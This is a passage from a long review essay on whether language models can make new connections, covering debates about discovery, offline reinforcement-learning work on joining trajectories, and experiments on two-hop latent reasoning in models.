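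Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, gave Patel a short version of this argument in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025). His rule of thumb is to ask what a model was trained to do, and prediction does not strongly reward making connections. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, raised a related problem in the 2026 interview. A valuable link between two distant fields is an unlikely continuation of a text, and most other unlikely continuations are worthless, so something would have to raise the probability of the valuable ones specifically.

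The argument is right that prediction never directly rewards a new connection, but it could do so indirectly. Authors have published many connections, and a model that learns to predict those may pick up a general way of relating facts that also works on a new pair. A model with limited capacity can also save space by storing shared structure once. If the two papers describe the same process in different words, one internal representation could serve for both. Experiments with two-hop questions, discussed two sections below, test whether anything like this happens. Patel's own answer to Sanderson was that the data matter more than the training objective. If a model trains on problems that require combining two fields, its training rewards combining them.

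### Gwern's missing search

A model that could recognize a connection between two facts still has to consider them together first. Among $n$ facts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In ordinary use, no process searches through these pairs. Someone who asks about migraines gets an answer about migraines, and hardly anyone asks about migraines and magnesium together unless they already suspect a link.

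In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern says that models lack two things people have. The first is learning from experience. A finished model's weights stay fixed while people use it, and Gwern knows of no person with that kind of amnesia who ever produced a major new idea. The second is thinking without a task. Ideas come to people in the shower or years after the event, often about something they had not been thinking about. Gwern suspects that the brain constantly tries out pairs of memories in the background and brings only the interesting results to consciousness.

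A program could do something similar with a language model:

1. Pick two passages at random from a large store of text.
2. Ask the model for a non-obvious connection between them, such as an analogy, a shared problem, a contradiction or a way to combine them.
3. Ask a second model, the critic, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the results that score well to the store, or train the model on them, so that later rounds can pair them with something else.

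The loop relies on criticizing ideas being easier than generating them, just as it is easier to enjoy a pun than to invent one. The last step lets the program reach combinations of three or more facts without searching for them directly. If facts A and B make an interesting pair, the program stores their combination and may later draw it together with C. It would miss sets of three facts that are interesting only when all three are combined, but Gwern thinks such sets may be too rare to be worth searching for.

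Almost every pair is useless, so the search is expensive. Gwern guesses from the human case that it might cost up to 20 times as much as the useful work, but in the same passage mentions a factor of about 100 for a good solution to a task. Both numbers should be treated as very rough. Restricting the search to the user's own subject would save money but might exclude the most valuable pairs, which may be the most distant. Few customers would pay this "daydreaming tax", so Gwern expects AI companies to pay it themselves and use the results as training data for smaller, cheaper models. Competitors could not easily copy the discoveries by questioning the finished product, because they would not know what to ask.

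The critic may be a bigger problem than the cost of generating ideas. Suppose one pair in ten million is valuable, and the critic approves every valuable pair but also one worthless pair in a thousand. In ten million attempts, it would approve one good idea and about 10,000 bad ones, and somebody would still have to check them all, perhaps in a laboratory. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in *Terence Tao* (2026) that AI has cut the cost of generating ideas almost to zero, and that the bottleneck is now verifying them. Gwern asks whether the results would need an outside check before the program stores them, but leaves the question open.

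Researchers have since tried loops like this. In *ReMIND* (2026), one module produces unusual combinations of concepts and another picks out the coherent new ones, but only some of the runs produced high-quality ideas. Ono Filho's *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) is more informative because it tested which parts of such a loop mattered. Three models trained only on prediction each continued ten opening sentences for 4,500 tokens. Every few hundred tokens, the program inserted the start of a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Compared with only penalizing repeated words, these interruptions raised another model's ratings of short passages by 1.2 to 1.4 points out of 10 for surprise and by 0.7 to 0.9 for connecting distant ideas. Adding a judge to the loop or keeping the earlier text in memory brought no further improvement.

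The models were small and mostly wrote fiction, so the result does not rule out Gwern's proposal, but that proposal depends most on the critic and the memory. Ono Filho also tried the interruptions on packing items into as few containers as possible, a problem where a program can check the answers. The interruptions produced three to four times as many valid and distinct methods, but the best method was no better than before. The judge was also easy to fool, because when sentences were inserted in a fixed order, the models often copied their own earlier passages, and the judge rated the copying as surprise and, above all, as connection.

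### Wolf and the obedient student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the problem is more basic than a missing search. *The Einstein AI model* (2025) describes how Wolf was an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but then a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that was not already in a book. Language models seem to Wolf like that kind of student. They fill the gaps between things people already know, which Wolf calls "manifold filling", whereas a breakthrough often contradicts what everyone has written. Copernicus put the sun at the center against nearly all the learning of the time, "despite all his training dataset", as Wolf puts it. Wolf later told Fortune (2025) that models predict the most likely thing, while a great discovery or work of art is seldom the most likely one.

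Voting discards rare good ideas along with rare mistakes. A low temperature removes a chess player's occasional blunder because few other players make it, and it would remove Copernicus's idea for the same reason. However, an idea that is improbable in general may be quite probable after the right prompt. If the prompt lists a theory's failures and then requests an alternative, the model is no longer predicting what the average textbook says.

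Wolf's argument also explains some missing discoveries better than others. The link between magnesium and migraines contradicted nobody and filled a gap between two known facts, so a model that was good at filling gaps should have found it. The same goes for one of Wolf's examples, the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known it as part of a bacterial immune system for years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Their proposal applied an old finding to a new purpose without overturning it.

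### Zahavy and the jump to new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives a more exact account of what might be missing. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case and derives the result. Induction finds a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from something surprising and invents a cause or a new rule that would explain it. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot do the kind of abduction that produces new scientific axioms.

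The argument rests on Einstein's general theory of relativity. Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to correct. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Experiments had also confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. A learner that improves only by reducing its prediction error would have had no reason to rebuild physics. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who would feel no weight, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see objects drop as they do on Earth. These thought experiments led him to the equivalence principle, which treats gravity and acceleration as locally the same. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached it by simulating physical sensations, and that a system trained on text cannot do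 this.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might have caught the mistake about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years. A model could also have noticed that Newton's physics clashed with the theory of electromagnetism. But Zahavy thinks it could not choose the axioms that resolve the clash. Zahavy therefore proposes a "world model", a simulated environment in which an AI can intervene, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable to see what happens. Zahavy limits this proposal to the physical sciences because mathematics has no physical environment to intervene in.

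The case study shows that fitting observations more closely would not have produced general relativity, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Their training error measures how well they predict text rather than planetary motion, and it need not determine what they can work out later when asked to resolve a contradiction. Zahavy reports no experiment in which a model is given the contradiction between the two theories and fails to propose the principle. People have also written at length about falling, lifts and weightlessness, and it is an open question how much of Einstein's simulation a model could reconstruct from those descriptions.

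### Connections that people missed

Scott Alexander, a blogger who joined Kokotajlo in the 2025 interview, replied to Patel that people fail in the same way. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that all four come from an old root to do with luck until they read it in a dictionary, even though the connection is easy to check. Patel answered with the example of the anthropologist David Anthony, who noticed that languages from India to Europe share words for wheels and carts. Since those inventions are only about 6,000 years old, Anthony inferred that the languages descend from one group of people, about a decade before genetic evidence supported it. Alexander attributed this insight to years of thought, good heuristics and some luck, and didn't think it happens automatically when somebody knows enough.

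Natural selection is an example from science. In the interview with Tao, Patel recalled that when the biologist Thomas Huxley read Darwin, he thought it stupid not to have had the idea himself. Darwin published it in 1859, almost two centuries after Newton's much harder *Principia*, and the Roman poet Lucretius had written something similar in the first century BC.

Such delays are only a partial answer to Patel. Many people miss a connection because they have never come across one of the two facts, but that can't explain why a model that has read both papers misses it. Alexander's words are a better example than Darwin because every English speaker has all the pieces in memory and still does not put them together.

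Others replied that hardly anybody had asked models for such discoveries. Tabarrok had joked in 2023 that models had probably made them already and "we just haven't asked them", though by 2025 he was less sure. Alexander imagined a program that compares every pair of words and records suspicious similarities on a scratch pad, and doubted that anyone had tried it. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke similarly argues that people also get their ideas by recombining what they have read, and that nobody had put nearly as much work into programs that help models have ideas as into programs that help them write code. But he is wary of crediting a model with whatever a search finds, since a random number generator attached to a test for primes will find primes without being a mathematician.

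### Separating the explanations

These accounts predict different failures, so an experiment could tell some of them apart. Researchers could train a model only on text from before the link between magnesium and migraines was discovered. They could ask it about migraines, then separately show it the paper on migraines and the paper on magnesium and ask how they might be related. If it finds the link only when shown both papers, it can make the connection but doesn't search for it on its own, as Gwern supposes. If it fails even with both papers, more searching will not help. Wolf proposes a similar test with recent discoveries, to see whether a model starts producing the right questions, but admits that it is hard to arrange because most models have been trained on nearly everything available.

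Researchers can also measure the yield of a deliberate search if they count every attempt. Tao told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, but that their successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". Without the number of failures, nobody can tell how many attempts a discovery takes or whether a better model would need fewer.

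The claim that models are structurally unable to make a jump is much harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as one. Wolf ruled out elegant new proofs and move 37, the famous surprise in AlphaGo's 2016 match against a Go champion, in advance because they are good answers to questions that somebody else set. People disagree even about general relativity. Patel suggested to Sanderson that it might only connect special relativity with an existing branch of geometry, whereas Zahavy thinks no combination of existing texts would have supplied the equivalence principle.

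## Can supervised learning join pieces of different trajectories?

Mazes and simple games are good for testing whether joining trajectories requires bootstrapping, because anyone can check whether a robot crossed a maze that no single recording crosses. In the junction example, bootstrapping found the 5-step route by passing value from B's recordings back along A's. Supervised learning has no such step, and the conventional view was that it could not join trajectories at all.

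### Asking for a high return

A supervised learner can use rewards without computing values. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, label each recorded step with its return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the trajectory. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict each action from the latest situations, actions and returns-to-go. At test time the user sets a high target, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. *RvS* (2021) puts such models in one family with others that receive a goal situation in place of a return. All of them maximize

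$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t,\omega),$$

which is behavioral cloning with one extra input, the outcome $\omega$ that the recording went on to reach.

In early tests, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 across nine of D4RL's locomotion datasets, against 63.9 for CQL, a conservative method that learns values by bootstrapping. Another task required the agent to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, with a reward only at the door. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%, apparently because CQL could not pass value back over so many steps.

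But neither result shows that the model joined pieces of different trajectories. Cloning only the successful trajectories solved the key task 95.1% of the time. On eight datasets, six from the locomotion tasks and two from a simpler reaching task, cloning the tenth of the data with the highest returns averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. The model may mostly have learned to imitate the best recordings when given a high target return. Chen and colleagues report that in the Atari game Seaquest, the model could sometimes use targets above the best recorded return, but it still played badly, averaging 2.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100.

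The junction example shows what can go wrong with a target that nobody reached. Every recording has a return of −10, but the best route would earn −5. If the user asks for −5, no recording starts with that target, so training does not determine which way the model goes. If it goes A's way, its remaining target at the junction is −3. Only B's recordings have that label there, so a model given only its position and remaining target will correctly follow B's route to the goal. If it goes B's way, it reaches the junction with a remaining target of +2, which is impossible.

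A model that reads the history has a further difficulty, because no demonstrator who took A's route had −3 left. Yet when Chen and colleagues removed the history, the score in the game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9. They suspect that history lets the model identify which policy produced the actions so far. Here, identifying A's policy would keep the model on A's route.

A high target return can also steer the model away from a good first step. In an example from *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022), one recording reaches the goal in three steps by a detour. Another goes straight to the square next to the goal, then turns the wrong way and loses ten points. The best route takes the direct first step and then the other recording's last step, for a return of −2. But the only recording of the direct step has a return of −11, and the detour has −3, so a model asked for a high return takes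 the detour. Q-learning, a bootstrapping method, finds the two-step route. The paper therefore relabels the recordings with values from Q-learning, so that bootstrapping joins the pieces and the supervised learner copies the result.

### What return conditioning can guarantee

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues worked out when the approach is safe. With unlimited data, the learned policy follows the formula given earlier for imitating successful cases, where success means reaching the target return. If no trajectory through a situation had that return, every action's success rate there is zero and the formula is undefined. The model's behavior then depends on how the network happens to generalize.

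Their main theorem has three conditions. At least a share $\alpha$ of the trajectories from each starting situation must have exactly the target return. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that each step has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of turning out differently from usual. And the program must lower the target by each reward it receives. If a task has $H$ steps and each gives a reward between 0 and 1, the policy then falls short of its target by at most

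$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

With ten steps, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in 1,000 reached the target, the bound rises to about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is 10. In a fully deterministic environment, the policy reaches any target that some positive share of the trajectories reached. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover returns above the best in the data.

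Good trajectories can also be too rare to learn from. In one deterministic example, the demonstrators seldom take the most rewarding action, and only target returns above $H/2$ favor the better first step. Fewer than one trajectory in $10^{H/2}$ has a return that high. For a 20-step task, that is fewer than one in ten billion. Bootstrapping needs recordings of each useful step, but they can come from different trajectories.

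Brandfonbrener and colleagues also directly tested whether methods could join trajectories, using a point that had to travel around a wall. In some recordings the point moved up from the starting area, and in others it went from the left side to the goal. A simple RvS network that was given only the current position did almost as well as the value-based methods, but only because it fell back on the usual behavior, which led up to the recordings that reached the goal. When the team added recordings that went to the right from the starting area, the network failed, and one of the two value-based methods struggled too. A Decision Transformer failed even without the added recordings, because every recording that started where it did had continued to the top.

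### Early comparisons with value-based learning

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared CQL with plain cloning, which receives no target. The table shows success rates for a simulated robot arm, with datasets of equal size. The noisy data included failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
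|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

CQL did much better when its data contained mistakes, probably because rewards let it learn which actions to avoid. Kumar and colleagues' theory is consistent with this. In tasks with a bounded total reward, their error bound for cloning grows in proportion to the number of steps, while their bound for conservative learning from sufficiently varied data grows with the square root of that number. Making a task four times as long therefore quadruples the bound for cloning but only doubles the one for conservative learning.

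The value-based method, CQL, was also hard to use. Without careful tuning, it was often no better than cloning. Even with tuning, it never succeeded in a large ant maze with expert data, where cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time. These comparisons date from 2022, and they don't establish whether CQL's gains came from joining pieces of different trajectories, because it could have gained by learning what to avoid.

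### Joining as generalization to unseen pairs

Researchers use "stitching" for several abilities, including picking out a good route that is rare in the data. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) study only the ability to travel between two situations that never occur in the same trajectory.

Suppose some recordings go from home to the station, and others go from the library through the station to the museum. A goal-conditioned clone would train on many trips that start at home and many that end at the museum, but none that do both. The usual guarantees for supervised learning assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't cover this combination. More recordings of the same people would not help, because none would go from home to the museum. A plain clone that ignores goals, however,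 would sometimes make that trip, by following one group to the station and then the other to the museum.

Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start–goal pairs used for testing in D4RL's mazes already occurred in the training data, which may explain why supervised methods had done so well there in earlier tests. They collected new data in which each demonstrator stayed within one region of the maze, with small overlaps between regions, and tested routes from one region to another. The Decision Transformer and RvS both did poorly. Ten times as much data barely improved the Decision Transformer, and adding layers made no difference.

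Some of the remaining successes did not come from joining trajectories. In a world of five situations, 3 of 10 training runs solved a route that required joining pieces of different trajectories. Those three models had learned to ignore the goal in one situation, where the recorded action always happened to be the right one. When the recorded actions in that situation were varied, all ten runs failed.

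Their remedy is to swap goals between trajectories. Suppose that in one training example, a person at home steps east and later reaches the station. The program finds a situation near the station in another recording, picks a later point in that recording, such as the museum, and makes it the new goal. The example now labels stepping east from home as the right move for reaching the museum. The rest is ordinary supervised learning, and the change takes about five lines of code. Swapping goals raised the success rate of RvS in five of the six mazes.

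In another test, one demonstrator collected only the first of two keys and another collected only the second. Each key was worth one point, and the researchers asked the learner for a return of two, which neither demonstrator had ever earned. Goal swapping improved RvS here too. Of these tests, this one comes closest to combining specialists, though each demonstrator's specialty was a simple task.

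The method needs to know which situations are close, and walls make distance in space misleading here too. Yu and colleagues found that measuring distance in steps helped avoid unreachable targets. A more basic limitation is that goal swapping shows the learner that a route exists, but not which of two routes is shorter. In the junction example, A's and B's first legs both lead to the goal, so the clone would still choose between them at random. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a maximized value estimate to the supervised learner.

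### Learning which situations lead to one another

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, change how the learner represents situations without changing the recordings. If the station and the museum have similar representations, a policy given the goal of getting from home to the museum will begin as if going to the station. From there, it can follow the route to the museum that it learned from the recordings.

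To get such representations, they train an encoder $\phi$, which turns a situation into a list of numbers, together with a predictor $\psi$, which guesses the encoding of a later situation in the same trajectory. The learner minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f\big(\psi(\phi(s_t)),\,\bar\phi(s_{t+k})\big)\Big]$$

alongside the usual cloning objective. Here $f$ measures the error of the guess, and $\bar\phi$ is a copy of the encoder that provides the targets and that this loss does not adjust directly. The program draws the number of steps $k$ at random, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$, so the average is $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0$ the learner predicts only the next step, while at $\gamma=0.99$ it looks 100 steps ahead on average. Lawson and colleagues call the method BYOL-γ, after an earlier one called Bootstrap Your Own Latent. Despite the name, it doesn't bootstrap values and doesn't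 use rewards.

For a single demonstrator, the method approximates what researchers call the successor representation,

$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf 1(s_{t+1}=s')\Big],$$

which counts how often the demonstrator will visit $s'$ after $s$, with later visits counting less. With several demonstrators, it approximates a mixture of their separate successor representations, because every training pair still comes from one trajectory. Nothing in the objective directly relates home to the museum. The link presumably forms because the network places both of them near the station.

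The team tested the method on OGBench, a set of goal-reaching tasks, many of which require joining trajectories. The method had the best average result of those compared and still performed well as goals moved farther away. Predicting only one step ahead helped much less, which supports their explanation that the representation must cover long stretches of time. So cloning can join trajectories without bootstrapped values, at least when the user names the goal.

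### Joining without bootstrapping

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether bootstrapping works in practice the way the textbook account suggests. Paths on a flat surface often cross, but paths through three-dimensional space almost never do. In most realistic tasks, trajectories likewise do not meet at an exact point where bootstrapping could pass value from one to another. The network therefore has to treat similar situations alike, and if it does this well, it might not need bootstrapping.

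They compared two ways of learning $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Temporal-difference learning bootstraps from the next estimate, while Monte Carlo learning uses the discounted total reward $G_t$ that actually followed:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow G_t.$$

Monte Carlo learning resembles supervised learning because each target is an observed outcome. Unlike a behavioral clone, the agent uses the values it learns to choose its actions.

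The paper distinguishes two kinds of joining. In exact stitching, one trajectory leads to a waypoint and another leads from the same waypoint to the goal. In generalized stitching, the trajectories share no waypoint, so the learner must work out how to connect them. To test both, the paper introduces a grid world in which an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target squares.

The Quarters task tests exact stitching on a 6×6 board. In training, the agent moves all the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent one. In the test, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do with two familiar moves in a row. DQN, a standard temporal-difference method, was nearly perfect with one box. The two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the diagonal move than on their training task, even with one box. DQN got worse as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes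 its success rate was 0%.

The agents often failed by carrying one box to the final quarter while others were still behind. Training never produced such arrangements, so the agents' value estimates for them were unreliable. This can't happen with one box, because training covers every square it might occupy. Four boxes can occupy a 6×6 board in 58,905 ways, and training covers only some of them. Bootstrapping can pass value between arrangements seen in training, but it doesn't stop the agents from reaching others.

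The Few-to-Many task tests generalized stitching on a 5×5 board where the agent cannot stray into unfamiliar arrangements. Some boxes already sit on their targets during training, but none do in the test. In one version, the agent trained on moving two boxes and then had to move three. Both temporal-difference methods and two of the three Monte Carlo methods did almost as well on the test as in training. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which the researchers think explored too little. Contrastive RL, a Monte Carlo method that learns which situations tend to follow which, also did well when trained to move three boxes and tested on four. DQN with temporal differences had the best results in the harder versions.

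This is good evidence that some kinds of joining don't require bootstrapping. But Few-to-Many may be an easy case, because an agent that has learned to carry any misplaced box to an empty target can do it once more, which is easier than combining two different skills.

### Whether larger models can replace bootstrapping

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the critic, the network that estimates values, from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024. The gap between training and test performance shrank for both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods, and they conclude that the critic's size matters more for joining trajectories than the choice between the two methods. But they ran this comparison only on Few-to-Many, where most of the gaps were already small, so it doesn't show that a larger critic would let the Monte Carlo methods succeed on Quarters, or DQN succeed with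 four boxes.

The result also seems to conflict with that of Ghugare and colleagues, who found that extra layers made no difference. But their Decision Transformer learned to imitate a fixed set of recordings, whereas the grid-world agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience and could correct their mistakes on the training tasks as they went. Larger networks may help only when the data are this plentiful and varied, or only when the learner estimates values, and the two papers' results aren't enough to tell which.

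Goal swapping, self-prediction and Monte Carlo learning have all joined trajectories, so the old claim that only bootstrapping can do this is wrong. The proofs about return conditioning still hold, and choosing among several possible joins still requires some measure of success. In the grid world, the rewards and goals provided that measure.

None of this settles what happens with a large, fixed collection of human behavior. In the grid world, a single agent learned from its own attempts, so it had no human demonstrators whose strengths it could combine. A more relevant test would train clones of increasing size on fixed recordings of specialists who each know one region of a maze, then check whether the largest clones can cross the whole maze without relabeled goals.

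## Do facts from separate documents combine inside a model?

Joining two trajectories means starting as one demonstrator did and finishing as another did. The nearest equivalent for written knowledge is a question whose answer requires one fact from each of two authors. Suppose one author writes that Russ is married to Hay, and another writes in a separate document that Hay was born in Showing, an invented city. Neither wrote where Russ's spouse was born, but a reader of both can work it out.

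### Questions with an unnamed middle

"Where was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from Russ to Hay and the second from Hay to Showing. Hay is the bridge, which the question describes but does not name. If $g(a,r)$ is whatever relation $r$ leads to from $a$, the answer is

$$c=g\big(g(a,r_1),\,r_2\big),$$

where $a$ is Russ, $r_1$ is "spouse" and $r_2$ is "birthplace". A model can answer silently, by giving $c$ at once, or it can write a chain of thought that names the bridge before the answer. The silent version is the stricter test of whether the facts have combined inside the model.

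There is some reason to expect training to teach models to combine facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial world in which each set of 5,000 facts forms 50,000 two-hop chains. A model that memorized the answer to every chain would have to store ten times as many answers as there are facts. Storing the facts and one general method for combining them takes much less space, so a learner biased toward compact solutions should find that method once it has seen enough chains. Abreu and colleagues base their case for skill generalization on this argument.

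Two-hop questions are easier than discovery in one respect, because they identify which facts to combine. The researcher who linked magnesium to migraines had to find the relevant facts without such a question. A model could answer every two-hop question correctly and still need the search that Gwern thinks is missing.

### Two demonstrators who each know half

Abreu and colleagues tested skill generalization on the same invented facts they had used for denoising and selection. This time each simulated demonstrator knew a single cluster of facts and made no errors. The team trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs by these demonstrators, plus up to 80,000 two-hop sentences that each used two facts from the same cluster. The test questions needed facts from two different clusters, so no demonstrator knew enough to answer them.

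The model recalled nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34% of the test questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. Simple shortcuts, such as always naming the entity most often paired with the second relation, would score 20%. If the model used such shortcuts whenever it failed to combine the facts, it combined them on roughly one question in six.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop sentences in training. But each demonstrator knows a limited number of combinations, so there are only so many of these sentences to train on. Rephrasing the single-fact paragraphs in varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rephrasing the two-hop sentences made no difference. The model answered more than 60% of the questions correctly when it used a chain of thought.

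### The two-hop curse

In an earlier experiment, models completely failed to combine facts from separate documents, a result that became known as the "two-hop curse". In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains like the one about Russ and fine-tuned (trained further) four existing language models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243, it contained only the two facts, in separate documents, with each fact phrased 30 ways.

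The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the 243 unseen questions when they could write out the bridge, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing it out. In the two models whose probabilities the team could inspect, the right answer was about as likely as a random one.

Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes on Llama 3. A transformer processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it can use the second fact only if that fact is stored in a later layer than the first. The team therefore trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this had almost no effect. Layer order could not have explained the whole failure, because facts placed at random would be in the right order about half the time. The other fix added a training signal that pushed the model's internal state toward the bridge.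 The model learned to do this for the chains it trained on, but not for new ones.

Llama 3 could combine facts under easier conditions. It answered some questions without writing out its reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was new. For instance, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, it could use what it already knew about Scala to say who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the old one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts, compared with the roughly 64% it would have answered if it had combined them whenever it knew both.

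Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model has to use the bridge in two ways that it learns separately. "Hay" is an output when the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, but an input when it learns where Hay was born. An internal state that helps the model produce the word "Hay" may be useless for looking up facts about Hay.

### Inferring a city from its distances

Another 2024 experiment, in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues), seemed to support the opposite conclusion. The training data gave distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and a single distance fits a whole circle of places. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the distances included some random error. After training on about 5,000 such examples for each hidden city, GPT-3.5 could often say what country the city was in and what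 people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

Other models inferred a coin's bias from separate flips, or a function's definition from separate input-output pairs. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, so it had probably worked out the hidden facts during training rather than when it saw the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions.

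The two results conflict less than they seem to. Treating City 50337 as Paris makes every statement about it easier to predict, so thousands of examples push the model toward that conclusion. The other experiment lacks this pressure, because knowing where Hay was born does not help the model predict whom Russ married. The distance task also requires the model to use the hidden city as an input to a calculation, a role that Balesni and colleagues think is missing from their own experiment.

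The City 50337 example is a poor analogy for combining what two specialists know, though. Its documents all give the same kind of evidence about one hidden fact, whereas a lawyer and a cryptographer would each contribute different knowledge.

### Facts that have never served as a second hop

Fine-tuning might store facts differently from a model's original training, in which case the curse would be weak evidence about ordinary language models. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. Their data described 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday and a university. Everyone had biographies that stated these facts one at a time. Some people also appeared in text that combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of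 somebody's friend. The others never did, and their friends and enemies all came from this same group.

Without any combined text, the models recalled 97% of single facts but correctly answered about 1% of two-hop questions. The team then tried eight ways of adding combined text about the exposed group. In models built like GPT-2, two-hop accuracy rose to as much as 76% for exposed people who did not appear in the fine-tuning data. For unexposed people, it stayed at 1% or 2% every time.

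Poor recall does not explain this difference. When the team repeated the experiment with models built like Llama 3, one model recalled 99% of the single facts about unexposed people but answered 1% of the two-hop questions about them, compared with 77% for exposed people. In the GPT-2 models, accuracy stayed at 2% when the combined text always named the bridge but rose to between 54% and 71% when the text omitted it, probably because only text without the bridge resembles a silent question. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% even for exposed people.

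This seems to conflict with Abreu's 34%, but *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) suggests an explanation. This is a different Zhang from the one behind the chess experiments. The researchers trained models on invented facts and controlled separately whether each of the two facts in a test question had been used in combined questions during training. The table shows accuracy on combinations that were new to the model. The last column is for a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers twice.

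| First fact used in combined questions | Second fact used in combined questions | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

For the ordinary transformer, the result depends on how the second fact appeared in training. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, that a model can use a fact as a second hop only if the fact appeared in that role during training.

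The August study also explains why. By the fifth of its eight layers, the model has identified the bridge in a two-hop question. In a question about a single fact, it has already found the answer by that layer, so the upper layers learn only to turn the answer into a word. In a two-hop question, those layers must start a new lookup from the bridge, and they can do this only for facts they were trained to look up that way. In support of this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a simple linear function reproduces almost exactly what the upper layers do with single facts, but not what they do with two-hop questions. Training only the upper layers on the missing facts, given as internal states instead of words, greatly improved performance on the cases that had failed.

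This probably accounts for Abreu's better result. Each demonstrator's two-hop sentences used some of that demonstrator's facts as second hops. When a test question began in one demonstrator's cluster and ended in another's, the second fact had often appeared as a second hop in training, whereas facts about Karmim's unexposed people never had. The two experiments differ in other ways, but this explanation also fits the steady rise in Abreu's scores as the number of two-hop sentences grew.

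Real writing may be closer to Abreu's data. A doctor who writes about magnesium often combines facts about it, which could help a model use those facts to answer a question about migraines even if the doctor never mentions migraines. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long documents in which related facts naturally occur together can replace their combined text.

### New facts in the wrong form

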